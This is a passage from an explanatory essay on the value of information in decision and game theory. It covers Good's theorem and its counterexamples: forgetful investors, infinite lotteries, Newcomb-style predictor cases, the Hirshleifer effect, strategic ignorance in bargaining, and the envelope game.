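Without the reports, investing is worth 3/7 − 4/7 = −1/7, so he declines. With them, he always remembers at least one good report. If he remembers only one, he thinks there is a 3/5 chance that both were good, so he invests. He therefore invests in every case, which makes the reports worth −1/7.

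Geanakoplos proves that information can never hurt someone who meets three conditions:

1. He never rules out the true state.
2. If he knows something, he would also know it in every state that he still considers possible.
3. Any two bodies of evidence that he might receive either contradict each other or are such that one contains everything in the other.

If the decision maker breaks any of these conditions, looking makes him worse off in some decision. The investor breaks the third condition, since remembering only the first report and remembering only the second are both compatible with two good reports. The agent with the clock breaks the second and third.

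Some errors are harmless. Geanakoplos imagines that a decaying ozone layer would give off gamma rays. Scientists would notice the rays and find out the cause, but they would not notice an absence of rays, and would then remain unsure whether the layer was decaying. They miss an obvious inference but never lose by looking, because they meet all three conditions.

The forgetful investor sees no reason to refuse the reports because he doesn't know that he forgets bad ones. If he knew, he could infer from a gap in his memory that a report had been bad. The agent with the clock knows how her eyesight works but still cannot make the corresponding inference. Ahmed and Salow therefore regard the clock as a problem even for people with none of the faults on Geanakoplos's list.

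### Infinitely many possible results

Good's proof averages over the possible results of an observation, which makes sense only if their probabilities add up to 1. If there are infinitely many possible results, their probabilities may not. Most theories require probabilities to be *countably additive*, meaning that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective theory of probability, required this only for finite lists. Such *finitely additive* probabilities allow a lottery over all the whole numbers in which each number has probability 0, although one is certain to win.

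Suppose somebody flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, he picks the number 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. If it lands tails, he draws the number from the infinite lottery. An agent can see the number, but not the coin, before deciding whether to take a bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 2 on tails. Without looking, she values the bet at −0.5 and declines.

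If she looks and sees the number 5, which has a probability of 1/32 after heads and 0 after tails, she concludes that the coin must have landed heads. She would conclude the same from any other number, so she knows that looking would make her take the bet, and she would pay up to 0.5 not to see the number. Yet she maximises expected utility, is sure that she will conditionalise, and can tell exactly what she has learned.

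The expected value of the bet is 1 given any particular number, but −0.5 overall. These values differ because the probabilities of the individual numbers are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to only 1/2. The other 1/2 is the probability of tails, and given tails, each individual number has probability 0.

If the lottery had a million tickets instead, high numbers would be a sign of tails. The agent would bet only if she saw a number of 18 or lower, and looking would be worth almost 0.5. A larger lottery would bring the value even closer to 0.5, but with infinitely many tickets the value would drop to −0.5.

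Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld discuss such cases in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008). Neth quotes their conclusion that if a theory of rational choice must never allow people to pay to avoid free data, the only candidate they know is "Bayesian decision theory with a single countably-additive proper prior". "Single" excludes the sets of probabilities that lead to dilation. "Proper" excludes priors whose total is infinite, such as the flat priors that statisticians sometimes use over an unlimited range. Since real instruments can give only finitely many readings, someone who rejects countable additivity could reply that the loss arises only in an idealised model.

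### Rational agents or imperfect ones

Neth's bettor is not irrational to fear that she will reason badly later. If all her friends have committed the gambler's fallacy, it would be less rational for her to be sure that she never will than to have this fear. The agent with the infinite lottery makes no mistake in reasoning either, so she is irrational only if rationality requires countable additivity.

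The clock is harder to classify, because philosophers disagree about how the agent should respond to her evidence. Pettigrew describes a proof by Miriam Schoenfield that the rule an agent should now expect to do best is to conditionalise on having received her evidence, instead of on the evidence itself. When the hand points to 1, the agent would conditionalise on having received the evidence that leaves 4, 1 and 2 open. She receives that evidence only at 1, so she would bet on odd and win 0.4. For agents who can update this way, Good's theorem holds for every kind of evidence, even false evidence.

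It is doubtful that the agent can follow this rule, since she does not know which evidence she has received. But ordinary conditionalisation may require that knowledge too, and if it does, people who accept the clock example cannot use this objection against Schoenfield.

Salow, in separate work, and Dmitri Gallow both argue that nobody should be able to arrange to become more confident of a falsehood by responding rationally to evidence. Salow concludes that people can always recognise their evidence, so the case cannot arise. Gallow proposes a different rule for updating. Pettigrew thinks the case can arise and that the agent should conditionalise as usual. On this view, her mistake would be to look at the clock when she is about to bet on odd or even.

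Simon Huttegger, following Skyrms, suggests that a change of belief is genuine learning only if the agent would want to undergo it before every decision it might face. A blow to the head or a hallucinogenic drug fails this test. On this definition, Good's theorem has no counterexamples, because nothing that an agent would rationally avoid counts as learning. Pettigrew objects that the standard is too high, because a glance at the clock also fails the test, even though it rules out several hand positions and never the true one.

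## When the decision to look has been predicted

In Good's proof, each state has the same probability whatever the agent decides. If somebody has predicted her decisions and set the payoffs based on that prediction, her decisions become evidence about the state, and philosophers disagree about whether she should take that evidence into account.

### Evidence and causes

An expected-utility calculation can go wrong if the states depend on the act. A student might decide not to revise for an exam because revising is a nuisance whether she passes or fails, forgetting that revising changes her chance of passing. The lecture notes *Evidential and Causal Decision* distinguish two ways to rule out such mistakes. *Causal decision theory* requires states that the agent's acts do not influence, while *evidential decision theory* requires states about which the acts give no evidence.

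Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, writes the two theories in a form that shows the difference. Let $K$ stand for the circumstances that the agent cannot influence, and let $u(A,K)$ be the payoff of act $A$ in those circumstances. Then

$$\text{evidential value of } A = \sum_K P(K \mid A)\,u(A,K),$$

$$\text{causal value of } A = \sum_K P(K)\,u(A,K).$$

An evidential agent judges an act by what it is evidence of, and a causal agent judges it by what it causes. The two agents agree about the pump because repairing it is not evidence that it was already damaged.

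They disagree about Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A player can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that one, and otherwise left it empty.

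An evidential player expects 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 from the opaque box alone and 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 from both, so she takes one box. A causal player reasons that nothing she does now can change whether the million is there. If $q$ is her probability that it is there, the opaque box alone is worth $1{,}000{,}000q$ and both boxes are worth 1,000 more, so she takes both.

### An offer to look inside

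Skyrms adds a free look under the opaque box before the player chooses, and assumes that the predictor is just as accurate for players who get this offer. A causal player can accept, since she will take both boxes whatever she sees.

An evidential player who looks will also take both, because that gives her 1,000 more whether she sees the million or an empty box. Once she can see the contents, her choice is no longer evidence about them. But the predictor has probably foreseen that she will take both, so she expects to find the box empty. Looking is worth 11,000 to her and refusing is worth 990,000, so she would pay up to 979,000 to keep the box closed. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, Wells calculates that she would pay up to 799,000.

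The loss comes from her later choice. If she could commit to taking one box whatever she saw, she could look and still expect 990,000. Anna likewise avoided the test because she knew what she would do with the result, but her preferences changed when the drink came within reach. This player wants money throughout, and only her evidence changes.

Schwarz uses the case to show how far Good's formula for the value of looking can go wrong. Suppose the player is sure that she will refuse to look and take one box, so that she is 99% confident that the million is there. The formula values looking at

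$$0.99 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 991{,}000,$$

which is 1,000 more than refusing. On the supposition that she looks, the probabilities are 1% for a full box and 99% for an empty one, which gives 11,000.

Good's proof still does not apply if the states are redefined as "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", whose probabilities do not depend on the act. With these states, a player who takes both boxes gets 1,000 if the prediction is right. But once she has seen the million, taking both cannot leave her with only 1,000. The observation has changed what an act pays in a given state, and the proof also assumes that this does not happen.

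### Two cases against the causal theory

Schwarz shows that causal agents sometimes have a reason to refuse free information too. In the example *Rain*, a player must choose a black or a white box and may first look out the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has filled the boxes based on whether he expected her to look.

| | Black box | White box |
|---|---|---|
| He expected her to look | 1 | 0 |
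| He expected her not to look | 0 | 2 |

She thinks the two predictions are equally likely. If she doesn't look, she takes the white box, which is worth 1 to her, while the black box is worth 0.5. If she looks, she becomes confident that the predictor expected it, so she takes the black box. But looking cannot change what is in the boxes, so a causal agent who is still deciding whether to look values the black box at only 0.5. Looking is therefore worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. It has this negative value whenever she thinks that the predictor foresees more than two-thirds of the looks that players take.

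The weather has nothing to do with the boxes, so on Good's calculation looking would not change her beliefs about them and would be worth 1, the same as not looking. But she also learns that she has looked. Whether it is raining or dry, her probability that the predictor expected her to look rises from 0.5 to nearly 1. Her posteriors therefore do not average back to her prior, so half of the proof fails.

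In *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, Maher (1990) calls an act symptomatic if it is evidence for a state that it has no tendency to cause. He shows that a causal agent may prefer not to use causal theory for the choices that follow such an act, and may refuse a free observation if she knows she will use the theory anyway. If she can control her future choices, she never has a reason to refuse. The player in Rain could commit to the white box and then look out of the window without loss.

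In Schwarz's *Middle Knowledge*, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes the player would take if she had no evidence in favour of either, and has put 1 dollar in that box. A witness hands the player a note that names one box as the one with the dollar. The player is 90% confident that the note is true. If she doesn't read it, she will take the predicted box and get the dollar. If she reads it, she will take the box it names and have a 90% chance of getting the dollar. Her expected payoff is therefore 0.90 dollars if she reads the note and 1 dollar if she doesn't.

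Good's proof undervalues choosing without the note because it equates the value of choosing now with the value of the best available act. The player does not know which box she would take, so each box is worth only 0.5 to her. But she is sure that whichever she takes will contain the dollar, so leaving the note unread is worth 1. Committing to a particular box in advance would be worth only 0.5. The result depends on the psychologist being more reliable than the note. If the psychologist were right only 80% of the time, the player should read the note.

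| Case | Agent | Value of not looking | Value of looking | Where Good's proof goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem with a look inside | Evidential | 990,000 | 11,000 | It uses the probability of a full box if she does not look |
| Rain | Causal | 1 | 0.5 | It ignores what the act of looking indicates |
| Middle Knowledge | Causal | 1 | 0.9 | It values a free choice as if it were the best single box |

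### Skyrms's version of the theorem

Skyrms accepts that Good's theorem fails for evidential agents but argues that it holds for causal ones. In his version of causal theory, a state is a set of causal preconditions that fixes the chance of each consequence of each act. He shows that the theorem follows if every possible result of the observation meets two conditions:

1. It makes no difference to how good a consequence is, given the act and the state. This is what it means for the information to be free.
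2. It makes no difference to the chance of a consequence, given the act and the state. The result can tell the agent which state she is in, but nothing more.

Skyrms thinks the second condition holds automatically if the agent has described the states properly, because the state and the act already fix the chances.

Schwarz finds this argument "hand-wavy" and takes the counterexamples as a sign that it is fallacious. Rain meets both conditions, since a dollar is worth the same in any weather and the weather does not affect what a player gets from a box with given contents. Yet the causal player should not look. The conditions don't prevent this because they concern the possible results of the observation, and the trouble in Rain comes from the decision to observe.

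Schwarz therefore rebuilds the proof with a separate probability function for each supposition, one for looking and one for not looking. The argument then needs three further assumptions:

1. Each result is as likely if the agent looks as it is if she chooses any given act without looking. The offer to look inside the opaque box violates this, and so does Rain if we count the fact that she has looked as part of what she learns.
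2. Given a result, each act is as likely to bring any particular payoff whether or not the agent knows the result. A plot summary that spoils a crime novel violates this.
3. Choosing without looking is worth as much as the best single act. Middle Knowledge violates this.

Even this version assumes that the things an agent might learn form a complete list of alternatives, exactly one of which is true. Schwarz points out that real learning never quite fits this assumption, because somebody who learns a fact also learns that she knows it, and the list leaves out the possibility that she does not know it. This does not matter in the manager's case, because the pump does not depend on what she knows. In general, if neither the decision to look nor the later choice is evidence about anything that affects the payoffs, evidential and causal agents make the same calculation, and Good's argument applies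 to both.

Skyrms also limits the theorem when the information comes from the agent's own thinking. Suppose a demon who predicts well has put money in the box he expects a player not to take, either 1,000 in box A or 1,100 in box B. As she leans towards one box, she comes to think that the money is in the other. If she may never reach a decision, further thought is not free, and she can do better by choosing at once.

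### Whether refusal counts against the evidential theory

A refusal to look cannot by itself refute evidential theory, because causal agents sometimes refuse too. The evidential player who keeps the opaque box closed also ends up much richer than the causal player who opens it. Defenders of evidential theory therefore ask, "Why ain'cha rich?" Causal players answer that they rarely had a chance to win the million, because their opaque box was almost always empty. Wells compares this with a game in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box only for players with blue eyes. If blue-eyed players tended to leave the 1,000 behind, they would end up richer than the others without choosing better.

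Ahmed (2019) argues against this defence in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*. In a Frankfurt case, a person does something of his own accord, but somebody else would have made him do it if he had been about to choose otherwise. The usual claim is that such a person lacks the opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this claim cannot also use the opportunity defence in Newcomb's problem.

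Wells looks for a problem in which everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for 6,000 or a bill for 4,000. The player can take the box for free or, pointlessly, pay 3,000 for it. A predictor then foresees which she will do and sets a light. He turns it on if the box contains the cheque and he expects her to take it for free, and off if the box contains the bill and he expects her to pay. Otherwise he tosses another coin to set the light. The player can look at the light for free, but has to pay 2,000 to decide without looking.

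If she believes that the predictor is never wrong, the evidential values of her two options are as follows, before any fee.

| What she knows | Pay 3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | 3,000 | 2,667 |
| Light off | −3,667 | −4,000 |
| Nothing about the light | −2,000 | 1,000 |

When the light is on, paying is a sign that the predictor expected her to pay. He would then have turned the light off if the box had contained the bill, so it must contain the cheque. If she takes the box for free, the cheque is only twice as likely as the bill. When the light is off, the chance of the cheque is one in three if she pays and zero if she takes the box for free. She therefore pays whatever the light shows, although beforehand she would rather take the box for free. A free look is worth −3,000 to her, so she pays the 2,000 fee to avoid it and loses 1,000 on average.

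A causal player looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever the light shows, and gains 1,000 on average. A coin flip determined what was in the box, so her gain is not a reward for being a causal player. Wells concludes that evidential theory is a bad guide here.

One reply is that the evidential player loses only because she cannot commit in advance to taking the box for free. Wells traces this defence to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who hold that a theory is not at fault for bad results that arise only when people cannot commit in advance. Wells answers that the causal player cannot commit in advance either, yet she does not lose. *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* instead denies that Wells has described a problem in which his claim is true. It derives four possible problems from his example and argues that evidential agents do at least as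 well as causal ones in each.

Other defenders change the theory. Richard Jeffrey, who developed its best-known version, and Ellery Eells explored requiring an agent to make only decisions that still look best once she knows she is about to make them. A player about to take one box would be nearly sure that the million is there, and would then see that taking both boxes is worth 1,000 more. Under this requirement she takes both boxes, and she loses nothing by looking inside. Skyrms objects that taking her own decision into account is itself a way of using free information, and that an evidential agent may expect to lose by it, in which case the theory gives her a reason not to apply the requirement.

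The essay *Can you control the past?* suggests that an attractive evidential theory would need a rule like "people should follow the policy they would have wanted to commit to before they learned what they now know." A player who follows this rule can look inside the opaque box and still expect 990,000, so the look is worth 0 instead of −979,000. But if she is one of the 1% who find the box empty, she must still take only that box, knowingly giving up the 1,000.

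David Lewis complained that evidential theory "commends the ostrich as rational", meaning it tells people to manage the news instead of the facts. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, but they don't think refusing to look inside the box is the best example, because the player who refuses is preventing a later choice that she now considers a mistake. They give an example in which no later choice depends on the information. Captors toss a coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red with probability 90% after tails and 10% after heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay a dollar to make any later light red regardless of the coin. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is sure he would decide the same way each time.

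If John does not pay, a red light makes him 90% confident that he faces torture. If he pays, he has seen or will see either two red lights, the second of which gives him no information, or a green light and then a red one, which cancel out. His confidence is then between 50% and 90%, and about 87% if he thinks he is equally likely to be at any of the red lights he might see. An evidential agent who cares much more about torture than about a dollar therefore pays, although paying cannot change how the coin landed.

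This argument depends on how somebody who may have lost his memory should reason. Some philosophers hold that John learns from the red light only that he sees red at least once. On that view, as Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge, paying does not lower the probability he assigns to torture, so an evidential agent has no reason to pay.

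## Other people who react to what the agent knows

Trading partners, customers and rivals often change their behaviour because of what the agent has learned, or what they think he has learned. The manager's regulator followed a fixed rule, but these people each try to make the best choice given what the others will do. Game theorists call the outcome a *Nash equilibrium* when everyone's choice is a best reply to everyone else's.

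### Two farmers and an announcement

One of two farmers will harvest 100 sacks of grain and the other will harvest nothing, and each is equally likely to get the grain. Each values his income at the square root of the number of sacks, so 100 sacks are worth 10 to him and 50 sacks are worth 7.07. If they agree now to split the harvest equally, each is certain of 7.07.

Suppose somebody announces who will have the good crop before the farmers can agree to share. The lucky farmer then has no reason to share. Before the announcement, each farmer's expected utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, compared with 7.07 if they share, so the announcement is worth −2.07 to him. He would get the same utility of 5 from 25 sacks for certain, so he would give up as many as 25 of his 50 shared sacks to prevent the announcement.

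Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) considers a market where people can trade claims on future goods but cannot produce anything. It shows that a risk-averse community would pay an outsider who knew the future not to reveal it before trading began. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. People can pool a risk only while they do not know whom it will hit. If everyone's future illnesses were already public, nobody could buy health insurance on ordinary terms.

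If the farmers sign first, the announcement doesn't harm them. Hirshleifer thought it more realistic to assume that people have already traded by the time the news comes out, in which case they have no reason to want or fear it. The effect is therefore strongest for risks that people learn about before they have had a chance to insure.

News can also improve production. If the lucky farmer could use the announcement to double his harvest to 200 sacks, each farmer's expected utility would be ½ × √200 = 7.07, the same as from sharing without the news. Any smaller improvement would leave both worse off in expectation than without the news.

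If only one farmer finds out and his neighbour does not suspect it, he agrees to share if his crop will fail and refuses if it will succeed. He expects ½ × 7.07 + ½ × 10 = 8.54, which is 1.46 more than if he had not looked, while his neighbour's expectation falls to 3.54. But if the neighbour knows that he has looked, his willingness to share reveals that his crop will fail. The neighbour then knows that his own crop will succeed and refuses, so both again expect 5. Looking openly does as much harm as the announcement, even though nobody has told the neighbour anything.

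In Hirshleifer's own example, many people have identical holdings of corn and do not know whether next year will be good or bad. Someone who alone learns the answer can sell his claims on the kind of year that will not happen, at the old price, and buy claims on the kind that will. His expected utility rises from 9.54 to 10.21, or to 10.88 if he also speculates on the change in prices. If everybody learns the answer, prices adjust at once, nobody's consumption changes, and expected utility stays at 9.54. Individuals may therefore spend real resources on information that is worthless to them as a group. If their holdings differ, as the farmers' do, the public news lowers their expected utility.

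Disagreement can instead lead people to pay for information that costs more than it is worth to society. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run, when finding the fastest horse is worth only $5 to society. An owner who is sure of winning $90 in bets will not pay for the race alone, but several such owners will pay for it together, because each expects the result to favour him. Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2003) studied public information in industries with competing firms and found that its value is positive in some classes of industry and negative in others.

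### A contractor who is better off not knowing

The farmers lose because the lucky one learns a fact. A player can also lose by learning a fact that everyone else already knows, simply because they know he has learned it.

A client is deciding whether to give a contractor a large job or a small one. The contractor can work to a proper standard, skimp on the wiring, or skimp on the plumbing. In any house he can profitably skimp on only one of the two, with equal odds for each, and he could find out which from a free inspection. The story is invented, but the payoffs come from a game by the economist Martin Osborne that Wheeler discusses, with a value filled in for its one free parameter. The client's payoff is listed first.

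| | Proper work | Skimps on the right part | Skimps on the wrong part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large job | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Small job | 1, 2/3 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Without the inspection, the contractor would have to guess where to skimp. Skimping would earn him an average of 1.5 on the large job, against 2 for proper work, and 1/2 on the small job, against 2/3. He therefore does proper work. The client can foresee this, so she gives him the large job, and each gets 2.

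If she knows that the contractor has had the inspection, she also knows that he will skimp, because skimping would then earn him 3 instead of 2 on the large job and 1 instead of 2/3 on the small one. So she gives him the small job, and each gets 1. The inspection is free and accurate, and the contractor uses it correctly, but its value to him is −1.

He could promise to ignore what he learned, but she would have no reason to believe him. If he kept the promise anyway, he would still have only the small job and earn 2/3.

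Liu's *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games* adds a version in which the client wrongly believes the contractor is uninformed.

| | Contractor's payoff | Client's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 2 | 2 |
| Inspection, and the client knows of it | 1 | 1 |
| Inspection, and the client does not suspect it | 3 | 0 |

The same information is worth −1 to the contractor if the client knows he has it and +1 if she does not. In a textbook version of the game, solved in *Solution for Problem set 3*, the client knows from the start which part is vulnerable. She still gives the contractor the large job as long as he does not know, and he is still worse off when he finds out. She learns nothing about the part from the inspection, so his whole loss comes from her knowing that he knows.

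### Ignorance as a commitment

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator often gains by being visibly unable to do something, such as make a concession. Ignorance can have the same effect. For example, a threat is pointless against somebody who cannot receive it, because he cannot give in to it. Similarly, the contractor who has no means of inspecting the house is in effect bound to do proper work. He gains because the client can see that he is bound, whereas Anna wanted to bind herself against her own later choices. According to the website Game Theory 101, ignorance can make a cooperative strategy believable, and private information can make it unbelievable.

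Two manufacturers of the same good are another example. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) describes the logic. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. If neither sees the other's output before choosing its own, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If one of them, the follower, can see the leader's output before choosing, the leader makes 6 and the follower's best reply is to make 3. The price is then 3, so the leader earns 18 and the follower earns only 9.

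She would like to warn him that she will make 4 units whatever he does. If he believed her, he would go back to making 4, because making 6 would earn him only 12. But once he has made 6, she earns 9 by making 3 and only 8 by making 4, so he has no reason to believe her. She would not need to persuade him if she could not see his output.

Bertschinger and colleagues also prove that, unless we restrict the changes allowed, almost every game has some small change that gives a player more information and makes her worse off. They measure the amount of information by a single number. A signal has many adjustable features, and the adjustments that raise this number fastest are rarely the ones that raise the player's payoff fastest, so some adjustment will raise the number and lower the payoff. The same can happen to a person deciding alone, if her sensor becomes more informative about things that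 don't matter to her and less informative about things that do. Blackwell's comparison excludes such trades, and the contractor and the follower are better informed even by Blackwell's standard.

Someone who knows more about the facts can also be less certain what other people will do. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, study global games, in which players have different information about the circumstances that determine their payoffs. They find cases where the better-informed player earns less than his rival in the only equilibrium, because he is less sure what the rival will do.

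### When others cannot tell that one has looked

Knowing more never hurts a player if nobody else's behaviour can depend on what he knows. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argues that the usual examples in which information hurts a player compare two different games, one in which everybody knows that he is informed and one in which everybody knows that he is not. Neyman instead places both situations inside one larger game and compares the player's payoffs there. If only his information improves, he cannot be worse off in equilibrium.

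Suppose the client thinks the contractor has had the inspection with probability $q$. The large job is worth $2(1-q)$ to her and the small one is worth 1, so she gives him the large job if $q$ is below 1/2.

| The client's suspicion | Uninformed contractor gets | Informed contractor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 2 | 3 |
| Above 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |

The informed contractor does better in both rows. Moving from the upper row to the lower one hurts him, but it also hurts an honest contractor who has never seen an inspection report. The same proof works in general. If others cannot detect whether an agent has looked at the information, they behave the same either way, so the agent faces an ordinary decision problem and Good's theorem applies.

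The contractor benefits from his ignorance only if the client can verify it. If he can inspect in secret, he will, and a client who understands this will suspect that he has, whatever he says.

### Pure conflict

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003) explains that private information can never hurt a player in such a game, even if the opponent knows that he has it. In equilibrium, each player gets the highest average payoff he can guarantee himself whatever the opponent does. Extra information gives him more plans to choose from and takes none away, so the most he can guarantee cannot fall.

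The inspection raises the contractor's guaranteed payoff from 2/3 to 1. But he was getting 2 without it, because the client was not trying to hurt him, and with it he loses the part of that payoff that depended on her trust.

But even a zero-sum player can be worse off if the opponent learns the same fact. In Lehrer and Rosenberg's example, two players are in game A or game B. Player 1 picks top or bottom, and player 2 picks left or right. Player 2 pays player 1 1 unit if they pick top and left in either game, or bottom and right in game B, and nothing otherwise. If the two games are equally likely, player 1's average winnings are as follows.

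| Who knows which game it is | Player 1's average winnings |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/3 |
| Player 1 only | 1/2 |
| Player 2 only | 1/4 |
| Both | 1/4 |

If only player 1 knows which game they are playing, he picks top in game A and bottom in game B and wins half the time, whichever side player 2 picks. If player 2 knows, she always picks right in game A and loses nothing there. Player 1 would therefore refuse a public announcement of the game, which would lower his average payoff by 1/12, but he would accept being told privately. Once player 2 knows, it makes no difference whether player 1 knows too.

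Lehrer and Rosenberg prove that private information in zero-sum games can affect the informed player's payoff in any pattern, as long as more information never lowers it. Information that both players get is not subject to that limit, and it can alternately help and hurt a player as both learn more.

### Shared interests, and an outsider with the facts

At the other extreme, the players may all want the same outcome. In *A Class of Games with Positive Value of Information*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1999) consider games in which, with the fuller information, one combination of payoffs is at least as good for every player as any other they could reach. They show that no equilibrium with less information can give any player more than that combination does.

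Players who know more can still do together whatever they could have done knowing less, so extra information can only add to the outcomes they can reach. If they all agree on which reachable outcome is best, the best outcome with full information is at least as good for everyone as any they could reach with less. It is also an equilibrium, because each player is already getting the most he can. This agreement is necessary in the sense that whenever players disagree about which of the best reachable outcomes they want, there is a game with the same reachable payoffs in which some player prefers an equilibrium with less information.

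The theorem guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but the players may settle on a worse one. *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance*, by Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues, describes two countries under public pressure to intervene in a war if they find evidence of chemical weapons. Each gets 30 if both intervene, 50 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. If each expects the other to intervene once there is evidence, intervening is the best reply, because it gives 30 instead of 0. If they think there is an even chance of finding evidence, searching for it lowers each country's expected payoff from 50 to 40, so neither looks. A firm agreement to stay out whatever they found would remove the harm, although public pressure might make it hard to keep.

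Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, use the term *maven* for somebody who knows things that matter to the players but does not take part in the game. They define the maven's *inducible set* as all the outcomes that he can turn into the game's only equilibrium by choosing what to tell the players. They use this set to derive a formula for what his information is worth to him.

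The example of the contractor and his client shows why such a person can profit from information that helps nobody. If an inspector keeps quiet, they get 2 each. If he openly gives the contractor his report, they get 1 each. Each would therefore pay up to 1 for his silence, so he could collect almost 2 in total, leaving both worse off than if he had never written the report.

### Blame and trust in experiments

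In *Strategic ignorance in ultimatum bargaining* (2013), Julian Conrads and Bernd Irlenbusch tested Schelling's idea in the laboratory. A proposer chose between two offers, and a responder could accept or reject the chosen one. One offer always paid the proposer more. A random draw determined whether it was also better for the responder. The responder always knew the result of the draw, while the proposer knew it in one treatment but not in another.

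Responders accepted almost every offer from proposers who could not have known the result, including unfavourable offers, so these proposers gained from their ignorance. Responders who cared only about money would have accepted any offer that paid them something, whatever the proposer knew, so the advantage seems to come from people's reluctance to punish someone they cannot blame. This reluctance is different from the credibility that protects the contractor. The experimenters decided who would be ignorant in these two treatments, so the comparison shows that ignorance can help a bargainer, but not that bargainers choose it.

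Staff whose employer checks how hard they work may work harder to avoid being caught, or they may take the monitoring as a sign of distrust and do less. Trimmer and colleagues report that some experiments, but not all, have found this fall in effort.

They also describe a case where the information could not affect the decision. Alice has decided not to hire Bob because his references showed that he was a liar. Her friend Carol offers an opinion of him, but Alice declines to hear it because, if it were favourable, Carol would be offended when Alice rejected Bob anyway. The only harm to Alice would come from being seen to disregard Carol's opinion.

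### Helping without looking at the cost

Christian Hilbe and Laura Schmid have reviewed models in which ignorance makes someone a more trustworthy partner. The central model is the *envelope game*, in which a player can check the cost of cooperating before she decides whether to cooperate. The following version uses invented numbers.

In each round, a helper gets 6 from her partner and can then do the partner a favour, which costs her 2 with probability 3/4 and 10 with probability 1/4. The partner gains 3 from a favour and loses 15 if the helper refuses. If the partner stays, another round follows with probability 0.8.

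A helper who always does the favour has an average cost of 4 and a net gain of 2 a round, which makes her future rounds worth 8 in total. If she has not looked at the cost, she does the favour, because she expects to lose 4 now and keep a future worth 8. If she has looked and the cost is 10, she refuses, because 10 is more than her future rounds are worth. Her partner gains 3 when she helps and loses 15 when she refuses, so if he stayed with a helper who looks, he would expect ¾ × 3 − ¼ × 15 = −1.5 a round. He therefore leaves anyone he sees looking.

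The helper therefore expects 10 in total if she never looks. If she looks openly, the partner will leave at the end of the round, so she keeps the 6 and does nothing for him, which leaves her 4 worse off. A single secret look would be worth 0.5 to her, because she could do the favour when it was easy and refuse it when it was not. As with the contractor, her ignorance protects her only if her partner can verify it.

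Whether she should look depends on the payoffs. If the expensive favour lowered her payoff by 7 instead of 10, she would do it even after looking, and the partner would have no reason to mind. If a refusal lowered the partner's payoff by only 3, he would gain 1.5 a round even if she refused every expensive favour, so she could look and keep 4.5 a round. Trimmer and colleagues add that the players can sometimes do better by sharing what they find than by staying ignorant, but that in some cases ignorance is best even when they can talk.

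Choosing not to look can also show a partner which helpers are reliable. In an extension of the game, some helpers face high costs more often than others. With the numbers above, a helper whose costs were high three-quarters of the time would have an average cost of 8 and lose 2 a round by always helping, so she would not copy those who never look.

People don't have to reason their way to this behaviour. Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak introduced a game of this kind in *Cooperate without looking* (2015) and found that the behaviour also emerges when successful strategies spread through a population by learning or evolution. Trimmer and colleagues caution that biological examples are not easy to think of. A better candidate may be an animal whose body gives away what it knows. If a fighting elephant seal knew that it would give up after a few more blows, its opponent might notice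 and hold on. A weak poker player may likewise do well not to look at his cards before the first round of betting, since a skilled opponent could read his face. Neither the seal nor the player can hide what he learns, so he can keep it from his opponent only by not learning it.

Knowing how long a relationship will last can also do harm. The helper does favours because there may always be another round. If she and her partner learned at the start which round would be the last, she would refuse the favour in that round, so he would leave before it. As with Anna's successive selves, the same reasoning would then apply to each earlier round, and there would be no favours at all. Much the same would happen if only she learned which round was the last, provided that he knew she had.

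## Beliefs that are pleasant or painful in themselves

Someone halfway through a crime novel would rather not hear who the murderer is, even though the information is free and accurate and nobody else cares whether she has it. *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021) describes a reader who asks a friend not to give away the ending so that it will have its full effect later. If the rest of the book is worth 10 to her when she doesn't know the murderer and 4 when she does, hearing the name now is worth −6. Hearing it after she finishes the book would do her no harm. Trimmer and colleagues note that almost everyone wants to wait for the punchline of a joke, while people differ over whether they want to know how a magic trick works.

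The reader loses because knowing the ending changes an experience she is about to have. A belief can also be unpleasant to hold, as when someone learns that she will become ill. Write $h(b)$ for the distress that belief $b$ causes and $V(b)$, as before, for the expected cost of everything else under the best policy. The value of a free signal is then

$$\Big[V(b) - \sum_y P(y)\,V(b_y)\Big] + \Big[h(b) - \sum_y P(y)\,h(b_y)\Big].$$

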